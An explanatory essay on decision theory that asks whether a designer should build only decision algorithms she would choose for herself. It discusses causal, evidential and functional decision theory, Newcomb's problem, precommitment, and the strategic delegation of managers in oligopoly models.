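# Must a designer build only decision algorithms she would adopt for herself?

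## How does designing a decision-maker differ from making a decision?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose when it cannot be sure of the outcome. *Decision Theory FAQ* (2013) describes its normative branch as the study of how a perfectly rational agent would choose.

Most normative work addresses someone who has to choose an act. A designer instead builds or instructs something that will choose acts later, in her absence, such as a program that bids in an auction. Usually, she should build something that chooses as a sensible person in its place would. In some cases, though, the design that does best performs acts that she would refuse to perform in its place. She could build that design anyway, or she could consider only decision-makers whose choices, or whose way of choosing, she would accept as her own. Whether she should limit herself in this way is disputed.

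The usual measure of a choice is its expected utility. Suppose a farmer has to decide whether to cut her hay today. An option is something an agent can choose at the moment of decision, and hers are to cut or to wait. She assigns each outcome a number, called its utility: 100 if she cuts and the day stays dry, 20 if she cuts and it rains, and 60 if she waits. If the chance of a dry day is 70%, cutting has an expected utility of 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 20 = 76. This is higher than the 60 for waiting, so she should cut.

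Now suppose she programs a mowing robot instead. She has to choose a decision algorithm, a procedure that takes an agent's information (here the forecast) as input and gives an act as output. The algorithm might calculate both expected utilities every morning, or it might only check whether the chance of a dry day is above 50%, the point at which the two options have equal expected utility. These are different computations with the same policy, where a policy is the full list of which act follows which input.

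The robot's best policy is to do what the farmer herself would do on each forecast, because the weather does not depend on how she programs the robot. If something in the world does depend on how she programs it, the robot's best policy and her own choices can differ.

### Causal and evidential decision theory

Expected utility leaves open which probabilities go into the sum, and the two standard theories differ on exactly that point.

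According to causal decision theory (CDT), one should choose the act with the best expected causal effects. A causal theorist separates what her act can affect from what it can't. She assigns a probability to each possible state of what she can't affect, uses the same probabilities for every option, and compares the options' expected values. If one option is better in every possible state, she can choose it without knowing the probabilities.

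Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the theory that one should choose the act that would be the best news. An evidential theorist weights each state by its probability given that she performs the act, so the probabilities can differ between options even when the act has no influence on the state. In *Functional Decision Theory*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) illustrate how EDT differs from causal decision theory with a problem they credit to Brian Skyrms. In this imaginary world, an arterial lesion makes people love smoking and, 99% of the time, also gives them a fatal cancer, while smoking itself does no harm. The agent values smoking at $1,000 and escaping cancer at $1,000,000. A causal theorist smokes, since abstaining cannot remove a lesion. A standard evidential theorist abstains, because smoking would be evidence that she has the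 lesion. Some refined versions of EDT recommend smoking, but Yudkowsky and Soares point out that they also give up EDT's usual answer to a more famous problem.

### Newcomb's problem

That problem is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick first published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box A, which holds $1,000, and an opaque box B, which holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor (a being or program) put the million in box B if and only if she forecast that the agent would take only box B. Her past forecasts of this kind were right 99% of the time. She has already made her forecast and left, and the agent may now take box B alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing").

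An evidential theorist takes one box. Given that she one-boxes, the chance that box B is full is 99%, so her expected payoff is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Given that she two-boxes, the chance is 1%, so her expected payoff is 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000.

A causal decision theorist takes both boxes. She gives some probability q to box B being full, and her act cannot change that now. One-boxing is therefore worth q × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth q × $1,000,000 + $1,000, which is $1,000 more for every value of q. In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, Wolfgang Schwarz states the general principle, which he calls Could-Have-Done-Better, that an agent should avoid an act if she can identify another that she knows would leave her better off. A one-boxer violates this principle because she knows that taking both boxes would get her $1,000 more, even if she doesn't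 know what is in box B. Schwarz reports Arif Ahmed's argument that any reason to accept this principle for single acts is also a reason to accept a counterpart for sequences of choices, and CDT appears to clash with some attractive principles about sequences. So it can matter whether we assess single acts or whole sequences even before anyone builds a machine.

Suppose that, the day before the forecast, someone designs a machine that will face the boxes. The predictor will examine the machine and fill box B accordingly. On average, a machine programmed to take one box will win $990,000, and one programmed to take both will win $11,000. An evidential theorist would calculate the same two averages, but the designer need not be one to use them. The program she installs is one of the causes of the forecast, so even if she reasons purely causally, she will count the $979,000 advantage as an effect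 of installing the one-boxing program.

The one-boxing machine earns more on average even if the predictor is only slightly better than chance. If the forecast is right with probability p, the one-boxing machine averages p × $1,000,000 and the two-boxing machine averages (1 − p) × $1,000,000 + $1,000. The first amount is larger when p is above 50.05%.

A person can take the designer's position toward herself if she can bind herself, or precommit, by fixing her later act in advance so that she makes no further choice. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine offering a CDT agent two bindings, one to one-box that takes effect before the forecast and one not to smoke that takes effect before any cancer spreads. She would gladly accept the first, because the predictor responds to how she is going to decide. She would refuse the second, because the lesion doesn't respond to her decision, so the binding would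 cost her $1,000 without reducing her risk of cancer.

Designing a machine does not by itself change the answer. Suppose the predictor had studied the designer last week, forecast from her character what kind of machine she would build, and filled the box on that basis. A causal designer would then build a two-boxer, for the same reason that she would take both boxes herself. The original case was different because her choice came early enough to influence the forecast.

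### Maximising over acts and over algorithms

Let s stand for a state of the world outside the agent's control when it acts (box B full, box B empty), P for probability and U for utility. An agent at the moment of decision has a set A of options. If she reasons causally, she solves this problem:

choose a from A to maximise Σₛ P(s) × U(a, s)

A designer has a set D of algorithms. Write i for an input that the built agent might receive and d(i) for the act that algorithm d gives on that input. Her problem is:

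choose d from D to maximise Σᵢ Σₛ P(i, s | d) × U(d(i), s)

Here P(i, s | d) is the probability of input i and state s if she installs d. In the design problem, these probabilities can depend on which design she chooses, whereas in the act problem they are the same for every option.

When P(i, s) is the same for every d, the two problems have the same solution. The designer's sum then splits into a separate part for each input, so she maximizes the total by choosing the best act for each input separately. This is true of the farmer's robot and probably of most everyday engineering.

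In Newcomb's problem, the state depends on the design, because box B is usually full for a machine that takes one box and usually empty for a machine that takes both. If both boxes are transparent, the input depends on the design too, because the machine sees whether box B is full. An agent who sees the million in box B can have $1,000,000 or $1,001,000. An evidential theorist now takes both boxes, as a causal theorist does, because she can already see what is in box B and learns nothing more about it from her choice. A designer still compares an average of $990,000, for a machine that takes one box whatever it sees, with $11,000 for a machine that always takes both. So designing and acting can call for different choices under evidential as well as causal decision theory. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, holds that two-boxing is the rational choice in this version, but grants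 that almost all the one-boxers leave with a million while most of the two-boxers leave with $1,000.

This gap can arise without a predictor. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a prisoner's dilemma between psychological twins who reason in the same way but sit in separate rooms. If both cooperate, each gets $1,000,000; if both defect, each gets $1,000; if only one defects, she gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. Defecting pays $1,000 more whatever the other twin does, so two causal reasoners both defect and get $1,000 each. But a designer who loads a single deterministic program onto two machines and gives both the same input can only choose between $1,000,000 each and $1,000 each, so she will write a program that cooperates.

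With functional decision theory (FDT), Yudkowsky and Soares try to bring the designer's calculation into the moment of choice. Under FDT, an agent should choose as if she were setting the output of her decision function everywhere it is computed, including in a twin's head or a predictor's model. An agent who follows FDT takes only one box in Newcomb's problem without having to be bound in advance. Whether she is right to do so is a separate question from whether a designer would want to build her.

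Algorithms also differ from policies because a predictor can reward an agent for how it chooses, not only for what it chooses. Newcomb's predictor responds only to what the agent will do, so any computation that ends in one-boxing earns the million. But Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a predictor who rewards only agents that follow the rule "pick the act that comes first in the alphabet" and punishes all others. They reasonably regard this as an unfair test of a decision theory, but a designer who expected her machine to meet this predictor would still install the alphabetical rule.

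### An exchange from 2010

In 2010 members of an online forum argued about this gap. Some of them had said that CDT loses in certain situations. A sceptic about the newer decision theories asked what it loses to, and whether the agents in those situations are free or a programmer has already made their decisions for them. An opponent replied that a programmer ultimately makes every decision of every agent, and asked where the sceptic would draw the line. The sceptic answered that the two have different points of view, since the programmer decides at one time, with his own goals and knowledge of the world, and the agent decides at another, with different values and knowledge. The sceptic concluded that a theory for advising the programmer is not superior to a theory for advising the agent, because they apply to different games.

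The sceptic named three differences, but in Newcomb's problem the order of events is enough to make designing a decision-maker differ from making a decision. Even a machine with its designer's aims and all her knowledge will calculate that taking both boxes brings in $1,000 more, if it weighs causal effects once it is in front of them.

The opponent's claim is true in the sense that once the designer has installed d and input i arrives, d(i) follows. But she chose d without knowing which input would come, and she may have no idea what d(i) is until the machine computes it, which is how the author of a chess program can lose to it. Even if a programmer does settle every act in advance, a causal theorist still gives different answers to "which program should I install?" and "which act is best, with the boxes as they now stand?"

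Another participant suggested treating the newer theories as unrestricted precommitment, where you can irrevocably commit yourself to any decision rule. You would surely not pick pure CDT. The sceptic objected that this changes the game by opening a channel of communication that the original problem did not contain. In reply, the sceptic was asked what a CDT agent would do with that channel, and what general commitment she would adopt and publish. That is a design question, and a CDT agent would use CDT to answer it. A causal theorist can therefore accept the whole line of thought, install something other than CDT, and still believe that CDT is the correct theory of choice.

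The opponent's point is stronger when applied to advice. The sceptic held that every normative theory assumes that the agent it addresses acts freely, since advising her would otherwise be pointless. By this the sceptic meant a modest freedom, compatible with determinism and useful at one level of description. A person in front of the boxes can take advice, but a machine with a fixed rule cannot, so only its designer can be advised. It is less clear whether this holds for a machine that itself weighs options, so whether there is a second game at all may depend on what the designer has built.

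### Three requirements a designer might impose

A designer may want her machine to choose as she would. One version of this is a free-choice requirement: every act the algorithm outputs must be one that a free reasoner with her aims would choose when the time comes. The requirement applies to the algorithm's output for each input, not to how it computes that output. Which algorithms it permits depends on the designer's theory of choice. It forbids a causal theorist to build a machine that one-boxes in Newcomb's problem, while an evidential theorist may build one that one-boxes in the ordinary version but not in the transparent one.

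The designer might instead impose a self-adoption requirement, building only algorithms she would adopt for herself if she could. She would then judge each algorithm as a whole, at the time of adoption, before it receives any inputs.

Or she might impose a same-deliberation requirement, under which the agent she builds must compare options and choose among them as she does. This governs how the agent decides but sets no standard for how well its acts turn out.

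The table takes a designer who is a causal theorist, works before the forecast, and has a one-boxing program available.

| Design | Free-choice | Self-adoption | Same-deliberation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her own reasoning, with a fixed exception for one-boxing | Fails | Can pass | Fails at the boxes |
| A lookup table of the acts she would choose | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| An exact copy of her reasoning, aims and beliefs | Passes | Fails | Passes |
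| A copy of her reasoning with different aims | Fails wherever the aims call for different acts | Fails | Passes |

The one-boxing design fails the free-choice requirement because a causal theorist in front of the filled boxes would take both. It can pass the self-adoption requirement because, the day before, she would choose to become someone who takes one. But she gains only from forecasts made after the change, so she would adopt a design that takes one box in those cases and still takes both when the forecast came earlier. The rest of the algorithm must also serve her well in everything else she expects to face.

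A lookup table lists an act for each input it covers. If the designer fills it in with the acts she would choose herself, it matches her choices on all of those inputs, but it never compares options. It will satisfy someone who cares only about conduct, but not someone who wants the machine to deliberate.

Surprisingly, an exact copy of a causal theorist's own algorithm satisfies two of the requirements of likeness to its designer but fails the requirement that she would adopt it for herself. If she could choose, before the forecast, between staying as she is and acquiring the exception for one-boxing, she would acquire the exception. For the same reason, she would not adopt any algorithm that takes both boxes, and the free-choice requirement forbids her to build any that takes one. If she imposed both requirements on a machine that will face Newcomb's problem, there would be no algorithm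 she could build.

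## Why might the designer's own free choice set the limit?

A designer who builds only what a free reasoner would choose needs a reason to limit herself in this way, because it can cost her $979,000 on average in Newcomb's problem. She might look for a reason in the idea that decision theory is about free choice. Advice is useful only to someone who is free to take it, an agent can choose only what is open to her at the time, and an agent can't deliberate about an act she regards as already settled. Each of these claims might seem to limit the designer to building free choosers.

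### Advice and who receives it

In the 2010 exchange, the sceptic held that a normative theory assumes that the person it addresses is free. Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, develops a related idea more exactly. His topic is the subjective ought, which concerns what a person should do given what she believes. Suppose you give a friend with a headache some pills that you have good reason to think are painkillers, but they are rat poison. You still did what you ought to have done in the subjective sense. Hedden wants this "ought" to guide people, to support praise and blame, and to help explain and predict what rational people do. It can guide you only if you are in a position to know what you ought to do.

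A decision algorithm need not be a kind of advice, so it may be a good one even if no free agent could accept it as advice. Hedden's condition on guidance requires only that the facts about what you ought to do be accessible to you in principle. You need not use the theory or even consider the question. Schwarz (2020), in *Objects of Choice*, notes that one can read decision theory as a description of how people choose, a prescription, or part of an account of what it is to have beliefs and desires. In his view, what goes through an agent's mind doesn't matter, as long as the option she takes best fits her goals and information. An engineer could hold a machine to that standard without supposing that anyone is advising it.

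Even if decision theory's only purpose is to give advice, the designer can still be the one who takes that advice. A paediatrician advises parents on feeding a baby, and nobody thinks the parents may feed the baby only what it would choose.

The demand for a free recipient may count against the free-choice requirement. Hedden finds it plausible that we cannot criticize an agent for an act if she was in no position to know that she shouldn't perform it. A machine with a fixed rule for one-boxing is in no position to know that it shouldn't one-box. So a causal theorist who thinks that decision theory applies only to free recipients can't accuse the machine of choosing irrationally and can assess only the designer, who chose well by causal standards.

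### What counts as an option

To work out what you ought to do, we need to know your options as well as your probabilities and utilities. Hedden points out that we can calculate an expected utility for any proposition, including that someone discovered a cure for cancer two weeks ago. That proposition has a very high expected utility, but there is no sense in which you ought to bring it about now. He sets three conditions on options: you must be able to do them, you must believe that you can, and which options you have must depend only on your beliefs and desires. Ordinary acts such as raising your arm can fail these conditions, since your arm might be paralysed without your knowing it. Hedden concludes that your options are exactly the decisions you can make now.

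This seems to exclude one's own algorithm. A person in front of the two boxes would like to have been a one-boxer when the predictor examined her, but she can't arrange that now any more than she can arrange the cure for cancer. Schwarz makes a similar complaint against FDT in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He imagines someone who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer $1. Under FDT the victim should refuse, because someone disposed to refuse would probably never have faced the threat. Schwarz replies that the victim already faces the threat and can no longer choose to avoid it.

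Hedden's view also counts against treating a policy as something an agent chooses. He holds that rational requirements apply to a person at a single moment, and that she must be able to meet them whatever her past or future selves do. Nobody performs a sequence of acts in a single moment, so Hedden does not count sequences as rational or irrational. The same would apply to carrying out a policy that covers several occasions.

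In *Objects of Choice*, Schwarz calls a decision available if the agent would make it given some possible variation in her beliefs and desires. Under his Ability condition, a proposition is an option only if some available decision would make it true. Under his Cover condition, her options must allow for everything that her available decisions could bring about. For example, a hiker at a junction must have an option that takes her left and another that takes her right.

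An option must also contain no information that the agent lacks. Suppose you are deciding whether to eat a blueberry that you are fairly sure is a poisonous tutsan berry. If "eat a blueberry" counted as one of your options, its expected utility would leave out the risk of poisoning, and you might wrongly conclude that you should eat it. But a description that presupposes very little may be too vague to tell one act from another. A marksman who adjusts to the wind selects among thousands of slightly different ways of holding his rifle, and he couldn't describe most of them. Schwarz therefore gives each inner state that controls an agent's behaviour its own label, which describes nothing. The agent then learns what tends to happen when it chooses a given label. For instance, a robot might learn that when it chooses a certain label, it moves left 80% of the time and otherwise stays where it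 is.

These conditions don't exclude algorithms as such. A person at the boxes has no available decision that would change which algorithm the predictor examined. But the day before, the designer can decide to install the one-boxing program, and the machine will then run it. Installing it therefore satisfies Ability, and a list of her options that left it out would violate Cover. Hedden's focus on single moments doesn't exclude it either, because the designer installs the machine's policy by a single decision, even though the machine carries it out on many occasions. So these theories of options explain why a person at the boxes can't choose her own algorithm, and they also imply that a designer can choose her machine's.

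Philosophers disagree about whether an agent's options depend only on her state of mind. *Options must be external* (2020) criticizes Hedden's conditions using Frankfurt-style cases, in which something stands ready, without the agent's knowledge, to stop her from making a particular decision. Such interference is possible whatever her state of mind. The article argues that if her options depend only on her mind, and she must also be able to take every one of them, then no agent ever has any options. It therefore lets options depend on facts outside the mind. Schwarz instead restricts decision theory to agents with full control over their decisions, while Mullen (2018) holds that a person's options are typically the decisions she is certain she can make.

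This dispute affects what the free-choice requirement means. Suppose a designer installs a cut-out that stops her robot from ever deciding to leave a building. The robot may represent leaving as an option, but she knows it can't leave. If she asks what a free reasoner would choose in the robot's place, she has to say whether that reasoner has the robot's real options or the ones the robot represents itself as having.

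### Can a deliberator predict her own choice?

Someone who is deliberating treats more than one act as open to her. Some philosophers infer that she can't also predict which one she will perform. Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, defends a weak and a strong version of this thesis. In the weak version, an agent choosing among options should regard each as a serious possibility. In the strong version, she should not assign any probability to her taking a particular option, though she may still be certain that she will take one of them.

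Levi supports the strong version with an argument about betting. Suppose a woman prefers tea to coffee, and someone offers her a bet that pays $10 if she chooses tea. She now has four options, since she can accept or refuse the bet with either drink. If the bet costs less than $10, she does best to buy it and choose tea, because she gets the drink she prefers and a profit. At $10 she breaks even, so that is the most she should pay, and it is also what someone certain of winning would pay.

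If her betting rate measures her credence, or degree of belief, then she is certain that she will choose tea. The weak version of the thesis then implies that coffee is not an option for her. The same reasoning applies to any set of options, so the options worth choosing are always the only ones she has. Principles of rational choice would therefore never exclude any of her options. To avoid this result, Levi concludes that she should not have such credences while she deliberates, at least not ones that fix her bets.

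Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out SELF-Prediction?*, examines this argument and a simpler one, that probabilities for one's own options are useless in making a choice. Levi quotes his objection that if the woman has any doubt about whether she will choose tea after buying the bet, she should hesitate to pay $10, since she might lose her money and can't make a profit. She may be willing to buy the bet and choose tea, but it doesn't follow that she is willing to buy the bet on its own. Levi answers that, by hypothesis, she can simply buy the bet and choose tea, so she has no reason for doubt. She would be buying the bet "on its own" only if she had no control over the drink, and he agrees that she could then assign probabilities to it.

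Levi's reply rescues the argument, but it also suggests that the bet is a poor measure of belief. The agent pays the full $10 because she can make herself win, so her price reflects which drink she prefers, not how likely she thought she was to choose it. Levi grants that his conclusion depends on equating betting rates with credences. He also allows that a deliberating agent can coherently have credences about her own choice, but he thinks they would play no role in her decision. Wolfgang Spohn, the other main defender of the thesis, shares this view. The formula for causal expected utility gives it some support, since the formula does not include the probability that the agent will perform act a.

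An agent's credence about her own choice may still enter the sum indirectly. In Newcomb's problem, the sum contains the probability q that box B is full. Suppose the agent thinks she has a 30% chance of one-boxing, and that the predictor is right 99% of the time whichever she chooses. Then q is 0.3 × 0.99 + 0.7 × 0.01, or about 30%. Without a credence about her own choice, she can't calculate q this way. A causal theorist doesn't need q in Newcomb's problem, because she takes both boxes whatever it is. But when no option is better in every state, what she should do may depend on what she expects to do.

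Hájek, in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, thinks credences about one's own options have many possible uses, and he tries to rebut the main arguments against having them. Liu and Price suggest in *Ramsey and Joyce on deliberation and prediction* that such disagreements are often about terminology. If we define credence by how a person would act, as in a model that goes back to Frank Ramsey, the thesis that deliberation rules out such credences is true, but we can easily extend the model to make it false. James Joyce rejects the thesis but accepts a principle he calls Evidential Autonomy, roughly that a deliberator need not fit her beliefs about her own act to her prior evidence about it. Liu and Price regard this principle as the same thesis in different words.

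Whoever is right, the thesis concerns a person's own choice while she is making it. If the designer's machine will do whatever she programs it to do, then predicting its act while she chooses the program comes close to predicting her own choice. But she doesn't need that prediction, because her sum uses the probability of each input and state given that she installs d, not the probability that she will install d. Levi objects only to unconditional probabilities for the options, so a designer can accept even his strong thesis and still compare designs.

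*Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) makes the related claim that outside observers can't always predict what an agent will do if she is free to choose, even if they have full information about her and her situation and she does not choose at random. But this kind of unpredictability would not distinguish people from machines, because a short program that reads a forecast of its own output and then does the opposite will refute every forecast it is given.

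### Can a programmed agent choose?

If only free agents can make decisions, a designer might wonder whether she could build an agent that makes decisions. In *Objects of Choice*, Schwarz points out that someone who falls out of a helicopter will hit the ground whatever she believes or wants, while which way a hiker turns at a junction depends on her beliefs and desires and on how she combines them to reach a decision. Decision theorists study choices like the hiker's, and Schwarz holds that these don't require libertarian freedom, which would be incompatible with determinism. He notes that AI researchers use decision theory while assuming that an agent's architecture and inputs make its actions predictable.

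By this test many programs can choose. A chess program would make different moves if it valued its bishops more. A lookup table has no goals to change, so it chooses nothing. A machine that one-boxes because of a fixed exception is also like the falling hiker, at least when it faces the boxes, because it would take one box whatever it believed about the predictor and however much it wanted the extra $1,000. But a machine that follows FDT could work out from its goals and beliefs that it should take one box, and it would take both if it learned that the predictor had filled the boxes at random.

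Determinism creates a problem about how such an agent should compare its options. In *The Mystery of Agency*, Schwarz describes Jack, who can get to town by bus for £2 or by limousine for £2,000. Jack would hire the limousine only if he were immensely rich, but nobody concludes that he should hire it because he would then be rich. We consider what would follow from his choice and ignore what would have led to it. In effect, we treat the choice as an intervention from outside the causal order, although we know it has causes.

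Schwarz shows that this is hard to reconcile with determinism. Jocasta believes that the world follows certain deterministic laws. Someone asks her whether it does, and she says yes because she wants to tell the truth. We want to explain why this was the right answer by saying that "no" would have been false. But given the laws and the past, she could only have said yes, so to imagine her saying no, we have to imagine that either the laws or the past were different. If the laws were different, "no" would have been true. If the past were different instead, the same problem arises when someone asks her about a past event that would have to change. Fusco defends CDT against a related dilemma from Adam Elga by using the fact that CDT's ranking of options can depend on what the agent expects to choose.

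Schwarz imagines how he would design a robot that has a database of goals and information and a processor that sends signals to its limbs. He could link the goal of raising the left arm directly to the wire that normally raises it, but if the robot were standing beside a wall, the same signal would press the arm against the wall. So he gives the robot a set of basic commands to choose from and lets it learn what each one tends to cause in different conditions. The robot never has to check whether it can issue a command. Schwarz also leaves the causes of the commands out of its database, partly so that the robot won't choose a command just because it would prefer the past that goes with it.

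This robot would represent its own choices as free interventions in the world, although its engineer could trace the cause of every one. Schwarz suspects that evolution designed people in roughly the same way, and that our view of our own choices as uncaused is a useful fiction. If so, a designer can make a machine that sees its options as open, as a human deliberator does.

A designer could have reason to leave out even the separation between a choice and its causes, which seems central to acting freely. Schwarz keeps the robot from reasoning backward from its choice to the past because the robot has no real influence on the past. This is a good reason in most settings. But suppose that a predictor will examine the robot before filling the boxes. If the robot's database links one-boxing with a full box B, and the robot lets that link guide its choice, it will probably win $1 million. A robot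 that counts only the effects of its commands will probably win $1,000.

### The exchange of 2014

The 2014 blog post *Causal decision theory is unsatisfactory* started an argument about whether an agent with fixed source code chooses anything. It describes a version of the twins' prisoner's dilemma in which two copies of one program each decide whether to give the other a token. Each ends up with $200 if both give and $100 if both keep.

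To evaluate giving, a program that follows CDT replaces its own decision with a constant "yes" in its model of the situation and leaves the other copy's decision unchanged. Keeping then looks $100 better whatever the other copy does, so both copies keep their tokens, just as two causal twins both defect.

A commenter who preferred CDT objected to updateless decision theory (UDT), on which one should act on the policy that looked best before one's present evidence came in, and to timeless decision theory, a forerunner of FDT. The commenter argued that any decision theory depends on the concept of choice. Under CDT an agent chooses an act, but under the newer theories it seems to choose its own source code. This did not fit the commenter's experience of free will, and it also looked circular, since the source code does the choosing.

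One reply was that these agents choose a strategy, not their source code. None of the theories makes a special assumption about free will, and they differ only in how an agent works out what would happen if it acted otherwise. The commenter asked how a program that cooperates because its copy will do the same could avoid, in effect, choosing the code they share. The answer was that the code already exists and produces both decisions, and the agent just runs it. The commenter objected that in that case nobody makes a choice and there is no need for a decision theory.

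A defender of the newer theories replied that making a decision means evaluating the outcomes of different acts and selecting one on that basis. This happens while the program runs. If we say only that the code "outputs cooperation", we leave out the comparison of options, which is the part we ordinarily call choosing.

Another participant, who sided with the objector, turned the worry into a dilemma. At the start of its deliberation, a program that faces its copy knows that the following propositions are either all true or all false:

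1. I was programmed to cooperate.
2. So was the other agent.
3. I will cooperate.
4. We will both end up cooperating.

The program's goal is for the fourth to be true. The four are either all true or all false, so choosing that the third is true means choosing that all four are, including the two about the past. So either the program can choose what happened in the past, or it does not control its own cooperation.

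On Schwarz's account of what an agent can do, this dilemma wrongly assumes that whoever controls one of the propositions also controls any other that must have the same truth value. The program can cooperate or defect because, with different beliefs or desires, the same code would have led it to a different decision. Those differences would not have changed the code, which the programmer had already written. The program therefore controls whether it cooperates but not how the programmer wrote it, even though it can infer either fact from the other.

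The participant foresaw that someone might single out the third proposition in this way, and asked whether the dispute was then only about words. Part of it may be, but part is about which facts the program should treat as varying with its choice. A causal theorist would hold the other copy's decision fixed, while under FDT the program should let it vary. The program compares its options and selects one in either case, so agreeing that it chooses doesn't settle which theory it should use.

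Some participants tried to avoid the conflict by removing impossible outcomes before applying CDT. Two copies can't make different decisions, so the program would consider only the outcomes in which both give or both keep, as a chess program considers only legal moves. It would then compare $200 with $100 and give its token away. The objection was that for a deterministic program in a deterministic world, only one outcome can happen, so removing every impossible outcome would leave nothing to compare. If the program instead removed only the outcomes it could prove impossible, its choice would depend on how it searched for proofs, and it might harm itself by ruling out too much. Levi's weak thesis suggests a limit on what it can rule out, since a program that deliberates has to treat each of its options as a serious possibility until it has chosen.

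One participant gave a technical answer to the worry about circularity. Stephen Kleene proved that a program can contain a complete description of itself, so it can reason about its own code without an infinite regress. The participant added that the complication disappears if we think of the agent as choosing only which output should follow which input. Statisticians do something similar when they look for the best rule for assigning treatments to patients. They compare the results of different rules without treating the rules as their own source code.

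Later in the exchange, someone suggested that an agent does all its real choosing when it settles its code, before the predictor examines it. Defenders of UDT answered that the program doesn't need this earlier step, because it can work out the best strategy when it faces the problem and then act on it. If they are right, a program can follow a strategy that a designer would have picked in advance and still make its own choice at the time.

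### From free choice to a limit on design

If decisions require freedom, at least in Schwarz's modest sense, then a lookup table makes no decisions. But it doesn't follow that nobody should build one. That conclusion needs a further premise, such as that a designer should build only things that make decisions. The claims about advice, options and self-prediction are about the person choosing, so they don't support this premise.

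A program that is already running can't affect whether someone programmed it to cooperate. But before writing the code, its designer can make all four propositions of the 2014 exchange true by an ordinary choice. She doesn't have to change the past, and she can do this whether or not the program will be free.

A rule to build only free choosers would also permit much of what a causal theorist might want to forbid. A program that follows FDT can compare its options, respond to its beliefs and goals, and take one box in Newcomb's problem. It is then as free as a program that follows CDT and takes both. If a causal theorist thinks she may not build the FDT program, her objection must be that it chooses wrongly. She then has to explain why she may not design a machine to take one box just because it would be wrong for her to do so herself.

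In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz insists that a victim of blackmail should pay the $1, but he treats it as a separate question which decision rule an engineer should build into an agent to get the most utility over its lifetime. He thinks the answer depends on the agent's environment. If someone were set to punish agents that use functional decision theory, for example, an engineer would be wise not to build one.

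## Which useful algorithms would the restriction exclude?

If the best decision rule to build depends on the environment, it depends partly on the other people there and on what they can find out about the design. People who can see how a machine will act may change their plans before it does anything. A designer can take advantage of this, but often only by building a machine that is set to do things she would refuse to do in its place, and the free-choice requirement forbids such machines.

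### Threats and commitment

Suppose a woman owns the only shop in a town and earns $10,000 a month. If a rival opens a second shop and she keeps her prices the same, each shop will earn $4,000 a month. If she starts a price war instead, each will lose $2,000. She threatens a price war to keep the rival out. But once the rival has opened, carrying out the threat would leave her $6,000 a month worse off than keeping her prices the same. The rival can work this out, so he ignores the threat and opens.

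Now suppose she installs a pricing program that starts a price war against any newcomer. The rival can inspect the program and she can't change it, so he stays out and she keeps her $10,000. The free-choice requirement forbids this program because a free reasoner with her aims would not start a price war after the rival had opened. The program never starts one either, because its predicted response keeps the rival out, but the requirement applies to its output for every input, including inputs that never arise.

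The economist Thomas Schelling gave the classic account of commitment in 1960. A player can gain by visibly giving up some of her options, because other people then adjust to what she is bound to do. The encyclopedia article *Strategic delegation* quotes his remark that it may also be rational "to select irrational partners or agents". If the shopkeeper had no program, she could put a hot-tempered nephew in charge of the prices, and he would serve her well as long as the rival had heard about his temper.

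### A manager who makes too much

In the 1980s, economists including John Vickers (1985) built formal models of this idea in which the agent is the manager of a firm. In *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (1987), Fershtman and Judd asked what owners who care only about profit should pay their managers to pursue. They found that when a few firms compete and the managers know one another's contracts, an owner will almost never want her manager to maximize profit.

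Their model gives simple results for two firms that make the same product. If the firms make Q units between them, each unit sells for 100 − Q dollars, and each costs $40 to make. The firms choose their outputs at the same time. If the first makes q₁ units and the second makes q₂, the first firm's profit is

q₁ × (60 − q₁ − q₂)

Firm 1's profit is highest when q₁ = (60 − q₂)/2, so the more one firm expects the other to make, the less it should make. If both firms maximize profit, their outputs are best replies to each other only when each makes 20 units. The price is then $60, and each firm earns 20 × $20 = $400.

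Suppose the first owner hires a manager and ties his pay to 0.625 times profit plus 0.375 times sales revenue. Only the profit part includes costs, so the manager behaves as if a unit cost 0.625 × $40 = $25. His best reply is therefore (75 − q₂)/2. The rival knows his contract and still maximizes profit. The two outputs are now best replies to each other only when the manager makes 30 units and the rival makes 15. The price is then $55, so the first owner earns 30 × $15 = $450 and the rival earns $225.

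The owner gains because the rival cuts its output. If the rival expects her firm to produce q₁, it will produce (60 − q₁)/2, and her profit will be q₁ × (60 − q₁)/2. Her profit is highest when q₁ is 30, so no other contract would earn her more against this rival. She does as well as if she had set her output first and let the rival respond.

She could not take the manager's place herself. If the rival makes 15 units, her best output is (60 − 15)/2 = 22.5 units, which would earn her $506.25. If she announced that she would make 30, the rival would expect her to make less, and each firm would still make 20 units.

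The free-choice requirement therefore excludes this manager, which costs the owner $50. Unlike in Newcomb's problem, it doesn't matter whether she accepts CDT or EDT. If she knows that the rival is making 15 units, she should make 22.5 under either theory. Like a free chooser, the manager compares his options and picks the one that best serves his aims, so the same-deliberation requirement would permit him. He fails the free-choice requirement because his pay gives him different aims from the owner's.

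### When both owners do it

The rival's owner can hire such a manager too. When both owners choose contracts at the same time, and each knows the other is doing so, they settle on managers who treat the unit cost as $28. The table gives the results for several pairs of managers. A manager who treats the cost as $40 maximizes profit.

| Cost assumed by first manager | Cost assumed by second manager | Outputs | Profits |
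|---|---|---|---|
| $40 | $40 | 20 and 20 | $400 and $400 |
| $25 | $40 | 30 and 15 | $450 and $225 |
| $28 | $40 | 28 and 16 | $448 and $256 |
| $28 | $28 | 24 and 24 | $288 and $288 |

Each owner now earns $288 instead of $400, although each has chosen the best contract given the other's. If one owner went back to an ordinary profit-maximizer, she would earn only $256. So a design that is useful to one firm can harm both when both use it. Buyers benefit, because the price falls from $60 to $52.

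A rule that forced both owners to satisfy the free-choice requirement would raise each firm's profit by $112. Whether this supports the requirement depends on the kind of competition. Fershtman and Judd also consider firms that sell somewhat different products and compete by setting prices. If one firm is sure to charge more, the other's best reply is to charge more as well. Each owner therefore wants a manager who is less aggressive than she is, and she gets one by penalizing sales.

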